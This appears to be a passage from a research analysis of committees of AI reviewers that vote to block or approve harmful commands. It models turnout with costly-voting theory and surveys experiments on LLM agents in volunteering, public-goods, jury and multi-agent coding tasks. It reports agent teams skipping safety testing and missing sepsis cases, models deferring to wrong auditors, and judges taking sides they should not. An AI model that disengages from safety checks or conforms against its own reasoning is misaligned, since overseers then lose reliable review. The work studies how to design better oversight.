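With α = 2, even a slight fixed correlation makes larger committees less reliable. The margin at the upper equilibrium still shrinks toward zero, while the number of effective votes can't rise above 100. The verdict therefore approaches a coin toss for any α. Full turnout is much more reliable because its margin stays at 0.2.

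### Identical copies

A company might fill the committee with copies of one model. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from the same model, which caps the committee at about 1.5 effective votes. Copies that receive the same input and use no randomness would all give the same verdict and together count as one vote.

Copies cause a separate problem for participation, though this is an inference from the theory, since Meir and Ghalme don't discuss copies. They assume that each reviewer's preference and cost are drawn together from a common distribution, independently of other reviewers', and that no positive cost is shared by a noticeable fraction of reviewers. The support functions therefore have no jumps. As the cutoff rises, objectors join a few at a time, and participation can stop just past a tie.

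Identical copies with the same instructions and computing budget are likely to find objecting equally costly and to estimate their influence equally. Suppose 101 copies review the harmful command, and 60% favour blocking it because their answers vary randomly. Approving has no cost, objecting has a cost of 0.3, and all copies use the rule of thumb with α = 1 and β = ½. If they expect everyone to vote, each estimates its influence at 50% and all the objectors vote, but if they expect no objections, the estimate is 16% and all the objectors abstain.

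Both expectations are self-fulfilling. When every objector votes, the committee blocks the command 98% of the time, assuming the random variation is independent across copies. When they all abstain, the command runs. The command and the reviewers' opinions are the same in both cases.

In a committee of 10,000 such copies, each objector estimates its influence at 5% even if it expects everyone to vote, so all of them abstain. A near tie is possible only if the copies choose at random, with about 72% of the objectors voting. At that rate, each copy is indifferent between voting and abstaining, as in the coin-toss equilibria that Gersbach and colleagues describe. Copies that settle the same comparison in the same way would not split this way.

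## How AI agents decide whether to engage

The identical copies weigh the cost of objecting against their estimated influence, as every reviewer in Meir and Ghalme's model does. Real AI agents may not decide this way. Training may have taught them to answer whenever a user asks, or to do only their assigned job. Their turnout would then not depend on the size of the committee or the expected lead, so nothing would push the vote toward a near tie.

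A direct test would let agents vote or abstain, charge them for voting, and vary how likely a single vote is to decide the outcome. No published experiment appears to do all of this with language models, but several do part of it.

### Voting experiments that leave out the cost

In most voting experiments, a language model can't abstain. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025), for example, the prompt asks each model for a yes or no on whether a company should hire a candidate.

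*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model will misreport its preferences to get a better result. The model sees everyone else's ballot, so it can work out exactly whether its own ballot changes the winner. But voting is free in this test, and the paper reports only the benchmarks for scoring models, not any model's choices.

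In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), agents choose whether to vote or abstain. Each agent imitates a person with a given background and political outlook, so its choice is a prediction of how such a person would act. It doesn't show when an AI reviewer would find its own vote worth the effort.

In *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked six AI agents to forecast how many of them would attend a conference. Each agent valued the conference at between 1 and 6, plus a bonus for every attendee. A formula then used the forecasts to determine who attended, so the agents never decided for themselves whether attending was worth the price.

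When the bonus was 0.75 and the price had risen to 5.99, the agents expected about four attendees, but the equilibrium used by Liu, Dou and colleagues has only one attendee. They call this gap "AI optimism". But under their formula, if all six agents expect four attendees, exactly four attend, so that forecast isn't clearly a mistake. Forecasts above six, the total number of agents, were plainly wrong. Even a clear finding of optimism would be hard to apply to voting, because extra participants make a conference more attractive but usually make a vote less likely to matter.

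### Volunteering at different costs

The Volunteer's Dilemma is closer to the reviewers' problem. Each player can incur a cost to provide a benefit to everyone, and one volunteer is enough, as in a committee where a single written objection blocks the command. A player is pivotal when nobody else volunteers. Under the rule in Meir and Ghalme's model, a player therefore volunteers if the chance of being pivotal is at least the cost divided by the benefit.

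Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, had copies of small open-weight models play this game for 200 rounds at four different costs. They compared seven families of models at three stages of training. The table gives the average share of players who volunteered when they could see up to 40 past rounds:

| Stage of training | Cost 12.5% of the benefit | 37.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
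| Trained only to predict text | 81% | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Then trained on demonstrations | 52% | 49% | 44% | 42% |
| Then trained on preferences or rewards | 46% | 43% | 37% | 34% |

Higher costs reduce volunteering, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. When the cost rose from 12.5% to 87.5%, the fully trained models' volunteering rate fell by 12 points, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium of a single round it would fall from 65% to 6%. A player should volunteer if the chance that nobody else will is greater than the cost. Suppose three players each volunteer 46% of the time. The chance that neither of the other two volunteers is then 29%, so at a cost of 12.5% every player should volunteer. If each volunteers 34% of the time, that chance is 44%, so at a cost of 87.5% nobody should.

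Repeated play complicates the comparison, because players who expect more rounds may take turns or retaliate. Still, raising the cost sevenfold changed behaviour much less than further training did. At every cost, models trained only to predict text volunteered at least 27 points more often than the models trained further.

The theory also predicts that players will volunteer less in larger groups. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) varied the group size from 3 to 10 players in the same dilemma, but its analysis of group size covers only how often players lied about what they would do. That rate stayed between 35% and 41% with no trend. This result doesn't test the prediction, because volunteering could have changed considerably while the rate of lying stayed the same.

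### Paying when payment can't help

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of habit. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability, called the risk. Split equally, the target is 20 units per player.

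In some situations in this game, a payment has no value to the player. When the risk is zero, a payment protects nothing. Later in a game, the pool may already have reached 120, or be too far behind to get there. A player that responded to its influence would stop paying in these situations.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models. The second column of the table shows what each model paid at zero risk when playing with five copies of itself. For the third column, the prompt used neutral wording and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The last column shows what each model paid after the outcome was settled, when its five partners always gave nothing or always gave the maximum.

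| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk with the goal stated | Paid after the outcome was settled (partners give nothing / the maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 / 16.2 |

Four of the five paid at zero risk, and two kept paying long after their payments could make a difference. The prompt didn't display the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the payments into a pool that had already reached its target. Such errors can't explain the payments at zero risk, which didn't depend on the total.

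The models also responded little to the size of the risk. At a risk of 10%, a player in a group that pays nothing keeps 36 units on average, compared with 20 if everyone pays an equal share. Yet four of the models paid about 20 units at every risk above zero. In an earlier experiment under these rules, people responded strongly to the risk. Their groups met the target in half of the games with a 90% risk and in none with a 10% risk.

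The models may have understood the payoffs. When asked separately, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually identified which strategy earned more on average. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly did. Extreme caution might explain paying at low risk, but not at zero risk.

The last round comes closest to testing whether the models responded to being pivotal. When the group needed every player to pay an equal share to reach the target, Qwen3-235B paid nothing in 92% of cases, which usually made the group fail. It paid nothing just as often when the other players' shares were enough. GPT-5.6 Luna skipped mostly when its payment wasn't needed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped once the pool had reached the target. At least these two of the five models therefore responded to whether their payment mattered, though neither did so consistently across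 the experiment.

The AI models reacted more to other players than to the risk. When Huynh and colleagues paired one model with partners who always gave the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok 4.20. The risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with the partners' behaviour. For a player that always chose the best response, the risk would have explained half. Meir and Ghalme's model requires some sensitivity to other players, because perceived pivotality depends on what others do. But Qwen3-235B paid more when its partners gave nothing, even though the group then could not reach the target.

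Models also seem to keep to a pattern in other games. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eleven models repeatedly chose how much to give to a common fund. People typically give less as such a game goes on, but seven of the models ended up giving more than at the start, three gave exactly the same amount, and only one gave less.

### Models that hold back

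Some models free-ride. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a game with a common fund. Each agent received 20 tokens per round. The experimenters multiplied contributions to the fund by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. Agents could also choose a fund whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

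An agent counted as a free rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer. The free-rider rate was 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview, two early models trained to reason at length before answering. It was zero for all four models without such training. But reasoning didn't always lead to free-riding. The rate for o3-mini was 7% at the low reasoning setting, zero at medium and 30% at high.

An agent can free-ride in this game without estimating its influence. If all seven agents share a fund, each token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that gives it, whatever the others do. No contribution can break a tie or carry the group past a threshold. The result suggests that some reasoning models responded to a private cost, but not that they would vote more in a close contest. The models are also old, and the newer ones that Huynh and colleagues tested mostly paid too much instead.

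Training can also make an agent contribute less without giving it any cost to weigh. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that after a planning agent and a reasoning agent were trained together, the reasoning agent contributed substantially less than the planner. The researchers measured contribution by suppressing the model's attention to a step and checking how much the later reasoning changed. This measures the step's actual influence, which may differ from any estimate the agent made when choosing it.

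### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied disengagement in work closer to a review. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

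The agents had to choose between safety and savings because they could not meet both goals. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so treating 95% of the sepsis patients meant treating at least 27. That alone would have cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 budget.

The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole task with a team in which a manager divided it among eight coders. It tested five Claude models, and all agents in a team ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

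Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models. It shrank to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it. These three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

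That percentage doesn't prove causation, because the researchers didn't assign which runs would include testing. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts with access to each run's final result, though it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

The explanation fitted less well in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Teams again did worse, but testing, discovery and fixing accounted for only 16% of the gap, and this share wasn't statistically significant. Only about 7% of ordinary team runs discovered the harm, compared with 27% in the sepsis task.

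Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to make teams behave more like a single agent. The table shows the average improvement in safety score over an ordinary team:

| Change | Sepsis task | Recommender task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 13 points | 4 points |
| Document stating the safety requirements | 15 points | 5 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points | 2 points |
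| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 9 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Combining this role with a safety document written by the manager worked best in both tasks, though Opus 4.6 teams still fell 8 points short of a single agent on the recommender. Group chat helped only some models. Peer review didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

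The document and the lead seem to work differently. Naming a lead made teams test and repair more. The document hardly changed how often they tested or found harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it led coders to make more cautious choices within their own parts.

### Responsibility or influence?

These results are about responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues didn't measure how much influence the coders thought they had. Their actual influence was large, since any coder could run the shared program and edit its files, and one diligent coder might have changed the result. The coders often didn't use that influence.

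A coder may have assumed that a colleague would test the program, so its own test seemed unnecessary. It would then have judged its own influence to be low, like a reviewer who wants the correct verdict and expects colleagues to be diligent. Or the coder may have regarded the whole program as outside its assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues favour the second explanation because agents tended to stay within their own tasks even when they saw harm they would have fixed if working alone. They add that users often want agents to stay within their assignments.

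One comparison gives the first account some support. In another version, the instructions told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix problems in any part. This didn't reliably close the gap, but naming a single lead often did. A coder with seven equally responsible colleagues has less reason to think its own check matters. But the lead also had an explicit safety assignment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of influence from the effect of role.

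Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, also prove that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent responsibility from spreading across a group. But they define responsibility as diffuse if several agents could each have prevented the outcome, whether or not any of them worked less hard because of the others.

More vigilance can also reduce how much agents get done. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four agents cooked soup together in a video game. Telling them to identify who was causing problems, and not just to point out bottlenecks, cut output by 37.5% in teams where nobody was misbehaving. An AI reviewer's participation cost can therefore include the work it leaves undone while checking on others.

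### Giving in is different from abstaining

Studies of "loafing" among AI agents can mix up abstention, which lowers turnout, with conformity. A reviewer that adopts its colleagues' verdict still votes, so turnout is unchanged, but reviewers' errors become more correlated.

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models problems along with a wrong answer endorsed by simulated AI auditors. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and from 100% to 23% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell as low as 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't yield on any of the study's three tests, even with five auditors.

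The models often reasoned validly but still gave the wrong final answer. In one condition with two auditors, 68% of the reasoning was valid but only 23% of the final answers were correct. Shehata and Li distinguish these cases from those in which a model disengaged from the task. Only disengagement resembles abstention, and a fall in accuracy alone can't show whether a model disengaged or reasoned validly and still answered wrongly.

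*POIROT* (2026) describes conformity without abstention. After a team of agents fails at a task, its members vote on which component caused the failure, and each can name several. Agents that had read one another's self-assessments still named the component they suspected, but added the one the other agents named. Unanimity rose in all nine set-ups. In one of the teams, sharing the assessments made the verdict wrong in about half of the cases and corrected it in none.

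AI judges may be reluctant to avoid taking a side even when there is no penalty for doing so. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had judges check claims against evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. The instructions explained when to use the "conflicting" verdict and demonstrated it three times. On 150 claims labelled as having conflicting evidence, a panel of three judges still chose "supported" or "refuted" 18.7% of the time. Four newer judges, tested individually, did so on 21.3% to 48% of the claims.

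When two of these judges were asked separately whether the evidence conflicted, they said it did for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side. The judges also took sides about as often when there wasn't enough evidence. One possible cause, which Xu mentions but doesn't test, is that training rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

A verdict of "conflicting" is still an answer, so it isn't quite an abstention. But the result suggests that AI reviewers may vote when they should leave the decision to better-informed colleagues. This is the opposite of the database committee's problem, where reviewers with useful judgements stay silent.

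### What this means for the model

The premise that agents engage according to their estimated influence has only weak support. The best evidence is that two models tended to stop paying when their payments weren't needed, and that agents volunteer somewhat less as the cost of volunteering rises. But agents also paid when there was no risk and after the outcome was settled, and results from the sepsis teams suggest that an agent's assignment matters at least as much as its estimated influence.

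However, when the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, three of the four models that had paid at zero risk paid much less. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 8 units at 10% risk and 20 units at 90% risk. Agents given an explicit objective may therefore fit Meir and Ghalme's model better than agents given only a task description.

If habit does govern participation, the database committee's participation doesn't adjust to bring the vote back toward a tie. Suppose each objector with a costly case writes it with the same fixed probability, regardless of cost, committee size or expected lead. Blocking then leads if that probability is above 60%. In a committee of 10,000, a probability of 70% gives 4,500 votes to block against 4,000 to approve, and a probability of 50% gives 3,500 against 4,000. Both leads exceed five standard deviations, so the leading side is almost certain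 to win, and enlarging the committee makes its victory more certain.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

A researcher could give the database committee's problem to AI agents and independently vary the expected number of votes, the expected margin and the cost of objecting. The prompt would also have to state what winning is worth, because participation cost is expressed as a share of that value. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) is a useful model. It gives agents the costs of relying on a partner and of checking the partner's work, then compares their choices with those that minimize expected cost.

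The three explanations predict different results:

| What governs engagement | More expected votes, same margin | Wider margin, same number of votes | Higher cost | Agent receives the job of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated influence | Falls | Falls | Falls once cost exceeds the estimate | No change if the expected vote is the same |
| Habit | No change | No change | No change | No change |
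| Assigned role | No change | No change | Little change | Rises |

The researcher shouldn't simply ask agents how influential they feel. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that the responsibility agents claimed for joint decisions was largely unrelated to how they behaved, and the players in Huynh and colleagues' game gave correct answers that they didn't act on. It would be safer to infer an agent's estimate of its influence from its choices, by finding the cost at which it objects half the time.

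The researcher could also use those costs to test whether a large committee is reliable. Suppose that, at a margin of 0.2, agents accept costs of up to 0.5 when 100 votes are expected, but only up to 0.05 when 10,000 are expected. A hundredfold increase in votes has cut their estimate tenfold, so β in the rule of thumb is ½. The researcher would then halve the margin to 0.1 while keeping 10,000 votes. If the highest acceptable cost doubles to 0.1, α is 1, which is exactly on the threshold. If it more than doubles, the leading side at the upper equilibrium becomes almost certain to win as the committee grows, provided that the reviewers' errors are independent. If it less than doubles, each side's chance of winning there approaches one half.

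## Committee rules that change who takes part

If reviewers judge their influence accurately, the database committee of 101 blocks the harmful command about two times in a million, although 60% of reviewers favour blocking it. Whoever sets up the committee can change that figure without changing anyone's opinion. The table applies one rule at a time to the same committee:

| Rule | What it changes | Committee blocks the command |
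|---|---|---|
| None: approving is free, blocking usually costly | | 0.0002% |
| Everyone votes for the verdict it favours | Turnout | 98% |
| Both verdicts take the same work | Costs of approving | 82% |
| A random panel of three decides | True influence | 39% |
| Reviewers think that only ten others vote | Perceived influence | almost never |
| Reviewers think their vote has an 80% chance of deciding | Perceived influence | 86% |
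| Each voter receives 0.8 of what winning is worth to it | Costs on both sides | 88% |
| Approval needs a majority of all members | Meaning of abstention | 98% |

These figures assume independent errors and reviewers who respond to cost and influence as the theory says.

### Compulsory votes

Panels of AI judges usually have full turnout already, because the software calls every judge on every item. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), for example, seven language models each judged 3,241 computer programs. Each model had to state its verdict in the first line of its answer, so it couldn't abstain, but it could still answer without checking the program.

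Careless votes dilute careful ones. Three careful reviewers who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct verdict 78% of the time. If six more reviewers join and vote at random, the committee is right 66% of the time, less often than one careful reviewer alone. In a large committee, random votes add variation to the count but don't increase the correct verdict's expected lead. If only a quarter of the votes are careful, that lead, measured in standard deviations, is half what the careful votes alone would give.

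Requiring people to vote can also make them more careful, since they can no longer leave the decision to others. *The curse of uninformed voting* (Großer and Seebauer, 2013) tested this with groups of three and seven. Each participant could buy a clue for 25 points that was right 75% of the time, and every member earned 200 points if the group decided correctly.

| | Three, voluntary | Three, compulsory | Seven, voluntary | Seven, compulsory |
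|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the clue | 35% | 47% | 27% | 38% |
| Voted without it | 25% | 53% | 29% | 62% |
| Group was right | 62% | 69% | 66% | 69% |

Compulsory voting increased clue purchases in both sizes of group, but it reliably improved accuracy only in groups of three. Uninformed votes accounted for much of the lost accuracy. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, the compulsory groups would have been right 3.7 and 9.4 percentage points more often. Each kind of group actually did worse on average than one member who bought the clue and decided alone.

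Whether mandatory voting leads more people to become informed depends on the price of information. *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* reports an experiment in which it led more people to buy information when information was cheap. The underlying theory predicts that it leads fewer people to buy information at a medium price. Rohde's University of Mannheim dissertation finds in theory that a small fine for abstaining always leads more people to become informed, but a fine large enough to produce full turnout does so only if voting itself is costly enough.

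One way to address careless voting is to let reviewers submit a blank verdict, so that a reviewer that has checked nothing can meet a voting requirement without adding noise. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro predicted that an explicit blank option would reduce uninformed votes under both compulsory and voluntary voting, and their laboratory experiment supported the prediction.

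Compulsory voting has another weakness on the database committee. The 98% in the table assumes that every objector writes its case, but if approving still takes no work, an objector can avoid writing one by approving. If only the objectors for whom writing a case takes no effort voted to block, the command would pass by about 91 to 10 on a committee of 101 reviewers. Compulsory voting therefore needs an easy way to object, or equal work for both verdicts.

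### The same work for both verdicts

Suppose the company requires approvers to write a case too, and their costs become like the objectors'. One in six approvers then has zero cost, and the rest have costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Blocking now leads at every cutoff because costs no longer depend on opinion. In the committee of 101, about 13 reviewers vote to block and 9 to approve, so the correct side wins 82% of the time.

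The costs don't have to match exactly. More zero-cost members favor blocking than approving as long as fewer than one approver in four can write its case at no cost.

This rule creates work on every safe command to discourage approvals of the rare harmful one. The company could instead make objecting easier, for example by accepting a one-line warning and assigning somebody else to investigate it. If objecting took no effort, everyone would vote and the committee would be right 98% of the time. Nobody appears to have tested either approach with AI reviewers.

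Even when taking part requires the same work from everyone, turnout may not be representative, because some people care more about the result. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) studies meetings where everyone faces the same cost of attending and the decision is a compromise, such as the median, among the attendees' favourite positions.

Suppose positions run from −1 to 1, a person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their favourite position, and attending costs 0.12. Equal numbers attend from the left and the right, and the attendees nearest the middle are at −0.3 and 0.3, so the decision is 0. A moderate at 0.1 could move the decision to 0.1 by attending, but would gain only 0.01, so they stay home. If an attendee at 0.5 stayed home, the decision would move to −0.3 and their loss would rise by 0.39, from 0.25 to 0.64, so attending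 is well worth the cost for them.

As a result, people with strong views attend the meeting and moderates stay away. If everyone who plans to attend has even a small chance of missing the meeting, the number who plan to attend stays below a fixed limit, however large the population is. The decision then often goes to whichever side happens to have more people present.

Osborne and colleagues give examples from American fishery regulation. In Rhode Island, conservation-minded sport fishers outnumbered commercial fishers at one public hearing, commercial fishers outnumbered them at the next, and the policy changed accordingly. They call this evidence anecdotal. Turner and Weninger (2005), in *Meetings with costly participation*, later found in data from the Mid-Atlantic clam fishery that firms that preferred extreme policies were much more likely to attend. Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2004)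 corrected an error about meetings with an odd number of attendees. In those meetings, the gap lies to one side of the decision but doesn't disappear.

The model doesn't apply directly to a vote to approve or block a command, because such a vote has no middle position. It fits better if each reviewer gives the command a risk score and the committee takes the median. The reviewers who stay silent would then be those who consider the command moderately risky.

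### Small random panels

The company could also draw a few of its reviewers at random for each command. Each of them then has more influence, but the panel has fewer votes. Which effect is larger depends on how costs are distributed:

| Panel size | Everyone votes | Voluntary, only objecting is costly | Voluntary, same costs for both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 39% | 59% |
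| 11 | 75% | 12% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | almost never | 82% |

When only objecting takes work, the best voluntary panel is a single reviewer, who knows that its vote decides the verdict. Larger panels do better when both verdicts take the same work, even though a smaller share of their members votes. A company that has already equalized the work would therefore lose accuracy by using small panels.

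For AI judges, the loss may be smaller than the table suggests, because at the error correlation Kohli measured, judges beyond the first five or so add little independent information.

The number of votes needed to act also affects members' incentive to check. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studies members who share a goal and gather costly information before voting. Like the nine reviewers who shared a goal, they gather too little. Persico shows that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, explain that under a unanimity rule, one vote rarely changes the outcome unless the other members are accurate enough to agree.

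Suppose three reviewers vote on whether to approve a command, harmful and safe commands are equally common, and each reviewer votes as its evidence suggests. Under majority rule, a reviewer's vote decides the outcome when the other two disagree with each other. If all three must approve, it decides the outcome when the other two approve.

| Each reviewer is right | Vote matters under majority rule | Vote matters under unanimity |
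|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 42% | 29% |
| 95% of the time | 10% | 45% |

Weak reviewers therefore have more influence under majority rule than under unanimity, and strong reviewers have less. But influence is only part of the incentive. With reviewers who are right 95% of the time, two approvals are strong evidence that a command is safe. A third reviewer whose own evidence suggests the command is harmful should object only if running a harmful command is at least 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one, which may well be true of deleting customer records.

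Koriyama and Szentes argue that making a panel too large is often not a serious mistake. In their model, members decide whether to buy evidence and then pool it. The best committee size is limited, but any larger committee does better than one with two members fewer than the best size. This result requires the value of extra evidence to fall quickly enough, and they show that this condition fails when each piece of evidence can only point one way or the other. A reviewer who reports just "dangerous" or "safe" supplies that kind of evidence.

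*Appointed learning for the common good (2022)* also finds that a committee under majority rule should be small but have more than one member. The paper ranks committees first by accuracy and only then by cost.

### Showing or hiding the tally and the panel's size

A running tally lets late voters see how much their votes matter. On a panel of 11, a reviewer who sees five votes on each side knows that its vote will decide the verdict, so if it objects, it will write up its case. Once six reviewers have approved, the others have no reason to work. A running tally can therefore save effort on settled questions and concentrate it on close ones.

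It also lets reviewers copy one another, and copied votes add no information. Shehata and Li found that some models give in to a wrong answer that others have endorsed. On the database committee, free approvals would probably arrive first and discourage objectors before most of them had voted. If the totals of earlier votes are published, reviewers who all react to the same total can also overshoot and send participation to the trivial equilibrium.

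*Accord*, the design for blockchain juries, keeps votes secret until voting closes. Each juror first publishes a code computed from its vote, a secret random number and its own key. Jurors disclose their votes only after all the codes are in or the deadline has passed. Nobody can work out a vote from its code, and including the key prevents one juror from submitting another's code as its own. A juror can still prove its vote to a briber by sharing the secret number.

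Hiding the panel's size can stop perceived influence from falling, as in Meir and Ghalme's example of reviewers who judge from a small sample. This can't help the database committee. Blocking leads there only if objectors with costs above 0.6 vote, but a reviewer who expects two or more others to vote can't put the chance of a tie above one half.

Hiding the committee's size from reviewers helps if both verdicts take the same work. A reviewer that thinks ten others will vote, and expects them to split 60–40, estimates its influence at 20%. In the committee of 101, about 34 reviewers then take part instead of 22, and the correct side wins 88% of the time instead of 82%. However, reviewers may guess the true size or learn it from published results.

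### Telling reviewers that their votes matter more

An operator could simply tell the reviewers that each vote is likely to be decisive. If they believe it, the size of the exaggeration matters. In the database committee of 101:

| Chance of deciding that reviewers believe | Committee blocks the command |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 100% | 98% |

The true chance is below 5% in every row. A moderate exaggeration, to 50%, wastes objectors' effort because most of them write their cases and the committee still usually runs the command.

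The evidence that such messages change turnout is weak. The polls Gerber and colleagues sent to voters barely changed turnout. Those polls weren't exaggerated, though, and no one appears to have published a test in which AI reviewers were given a false figure.

The rule is also deceptive, and reviewers can discover this from past results. At a belief of 80% in a committee of 10,000, blocking wins by about 1,000 votes, so reviewers can see that no single vote decided the outcome. Those who then judge their influence accurately stop objecting, and they have reason to distrust the operator's other instructions too.

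An honest instruction could have the same effect on participation. The operator can tell every reviewer to write its case whenever the cost is below 0.8, because the committee fails if each reviewer weighs only its own influence. The operator then sets a policy without making a false claim about any one vote. Naming one agent as safety lead, which helped the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, also gives that agent a reason to act that doesn't depend on a mistaken belief.

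### Fees and stakes

Paying people to attend is an old way to raise turnout. Osborne and colleagues note that no more than about 6,000 of some 30,000 eligible citizens attended the Athenian assembly in the fifth century BC. In the fourth century, Athens began paying citizens about a day's wage to attend.

Paying members of the database committee a flat fee for voting has the same effect as giving them a stronger sense of duty to vote, so the fee must exceed about 0.6 times the value of winning for blocking to lead. At 0.8 times that value, the company would pay about 92 voters, about 50 of whom would have voted without a fee.

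A bonus for everyone on the winning side would instead raise the value of winning. Under Meir and Ghalme's result on growing stakes, the majority is reliable only if that value increases faster than the square root of the committee's size. A committee a hundred times larger would need each member's stake to be more than ten times higher, and the total stake to be more than a thousand times higher.

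*Accord*, published in October 2026, rewards jurors whose votes match the final ruling, whether or not their votes changed it, so a juror with almost no influence still has a reason to vote. Jurors put up collateral to join a pool, and the system draws them at random, with better odds for those who put up more.

In its worked example, a client and a software developer disagree about a payment of 2,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Three jurors decide the case for a fee of 5 USDC each, and each has staked at least 1,000 units of collateral. After a 2–1 ruling, the two jurors in the majority receive 7 USDC each and share the 200 units that the third juror loses. A juror who fails to disclose a vote also loses 200 units, so staying silent doesn't avoid the penalty for voting with the minority.

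The main objection is that the system pays jurors for agreement rather than truth. If 95% of proposed commands are safe and each juror expects the others to approve without reading, doing the same is the easiest way to earn the fee. *Accord* responds to this objection with a right to appeal. Appeals enlarge the panel from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and finally 31, and the last ruling determines who gains and loses in every round. So a juror who was outvoted at first but agrees with the last ruling can collect the first round's whole fee pot.

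Someone must be willing to pay for those appeals. The last one requires 63 times a juror's fee, or 315 USDC in the example, about half of it as a refundable deposit. Appeals also don't help if one party controls most of the collateral. An attacker with 40% of it has a majority on 35% of three-member panels but only 13% of 31-member panels. With 60%, the attacker has a majority on 65% of three-member panels and 87% of 31-member panels, so the larger panel makes capture more likely.

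*Accord* reports that Kleros, an older system of this kind on the Ethereum blockchain, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. This shows that people will serve as jurors for pay, but not how often they were right. *Accord* also lists among its applications a "verdict gate", in which a ruling would control whether an action runs. The example dispute takes about four days, which is too slow for most database commands. AI jurors would respond to fees only if their training or instructions made them care about earning money.

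### A second check on close votes

A committee can also accept the votes it gets and spend extra effort only where the result is in doubt. Shu tested this on programming problems. The extra check ran a program on 20% of its problem's tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. On a panel of seven, replacing one judge's vote can change only a 4–3 verdict, so Shu ran the check only in those cases and let it replace one vote on the majority side.

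| Method | Share of programs that get the check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven judges | 0% | 82.4% |
| Seven judges, check after 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | 0% | 87.2% |
| Check alone | 100% | 87.6% |

The gain comes from the close cases, which were 16.2% of the total. The panel was right on 62.1% of them and the check on 81.7%, a difference of 19.6 points, so overall accuracy rose by 3.2 points. When the check replaced a randomly chosen judge, accuracy still rose, but the number of effective votes stayed at about 2.6. A statistic about the whole panel can therefore fail to reflect an improvement in the close cases.

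But the panel did worse than its best judge, and worse than the check alone. Running the tests took about 0.05 seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for one judge's answer, so there was little reason to ration them here. Shu recommends the method only where a panel is required for another reason, such as an audit rule that requires verdicts from several providers. The method makes more sense when the extra check is expensive, as a human investigation would be.

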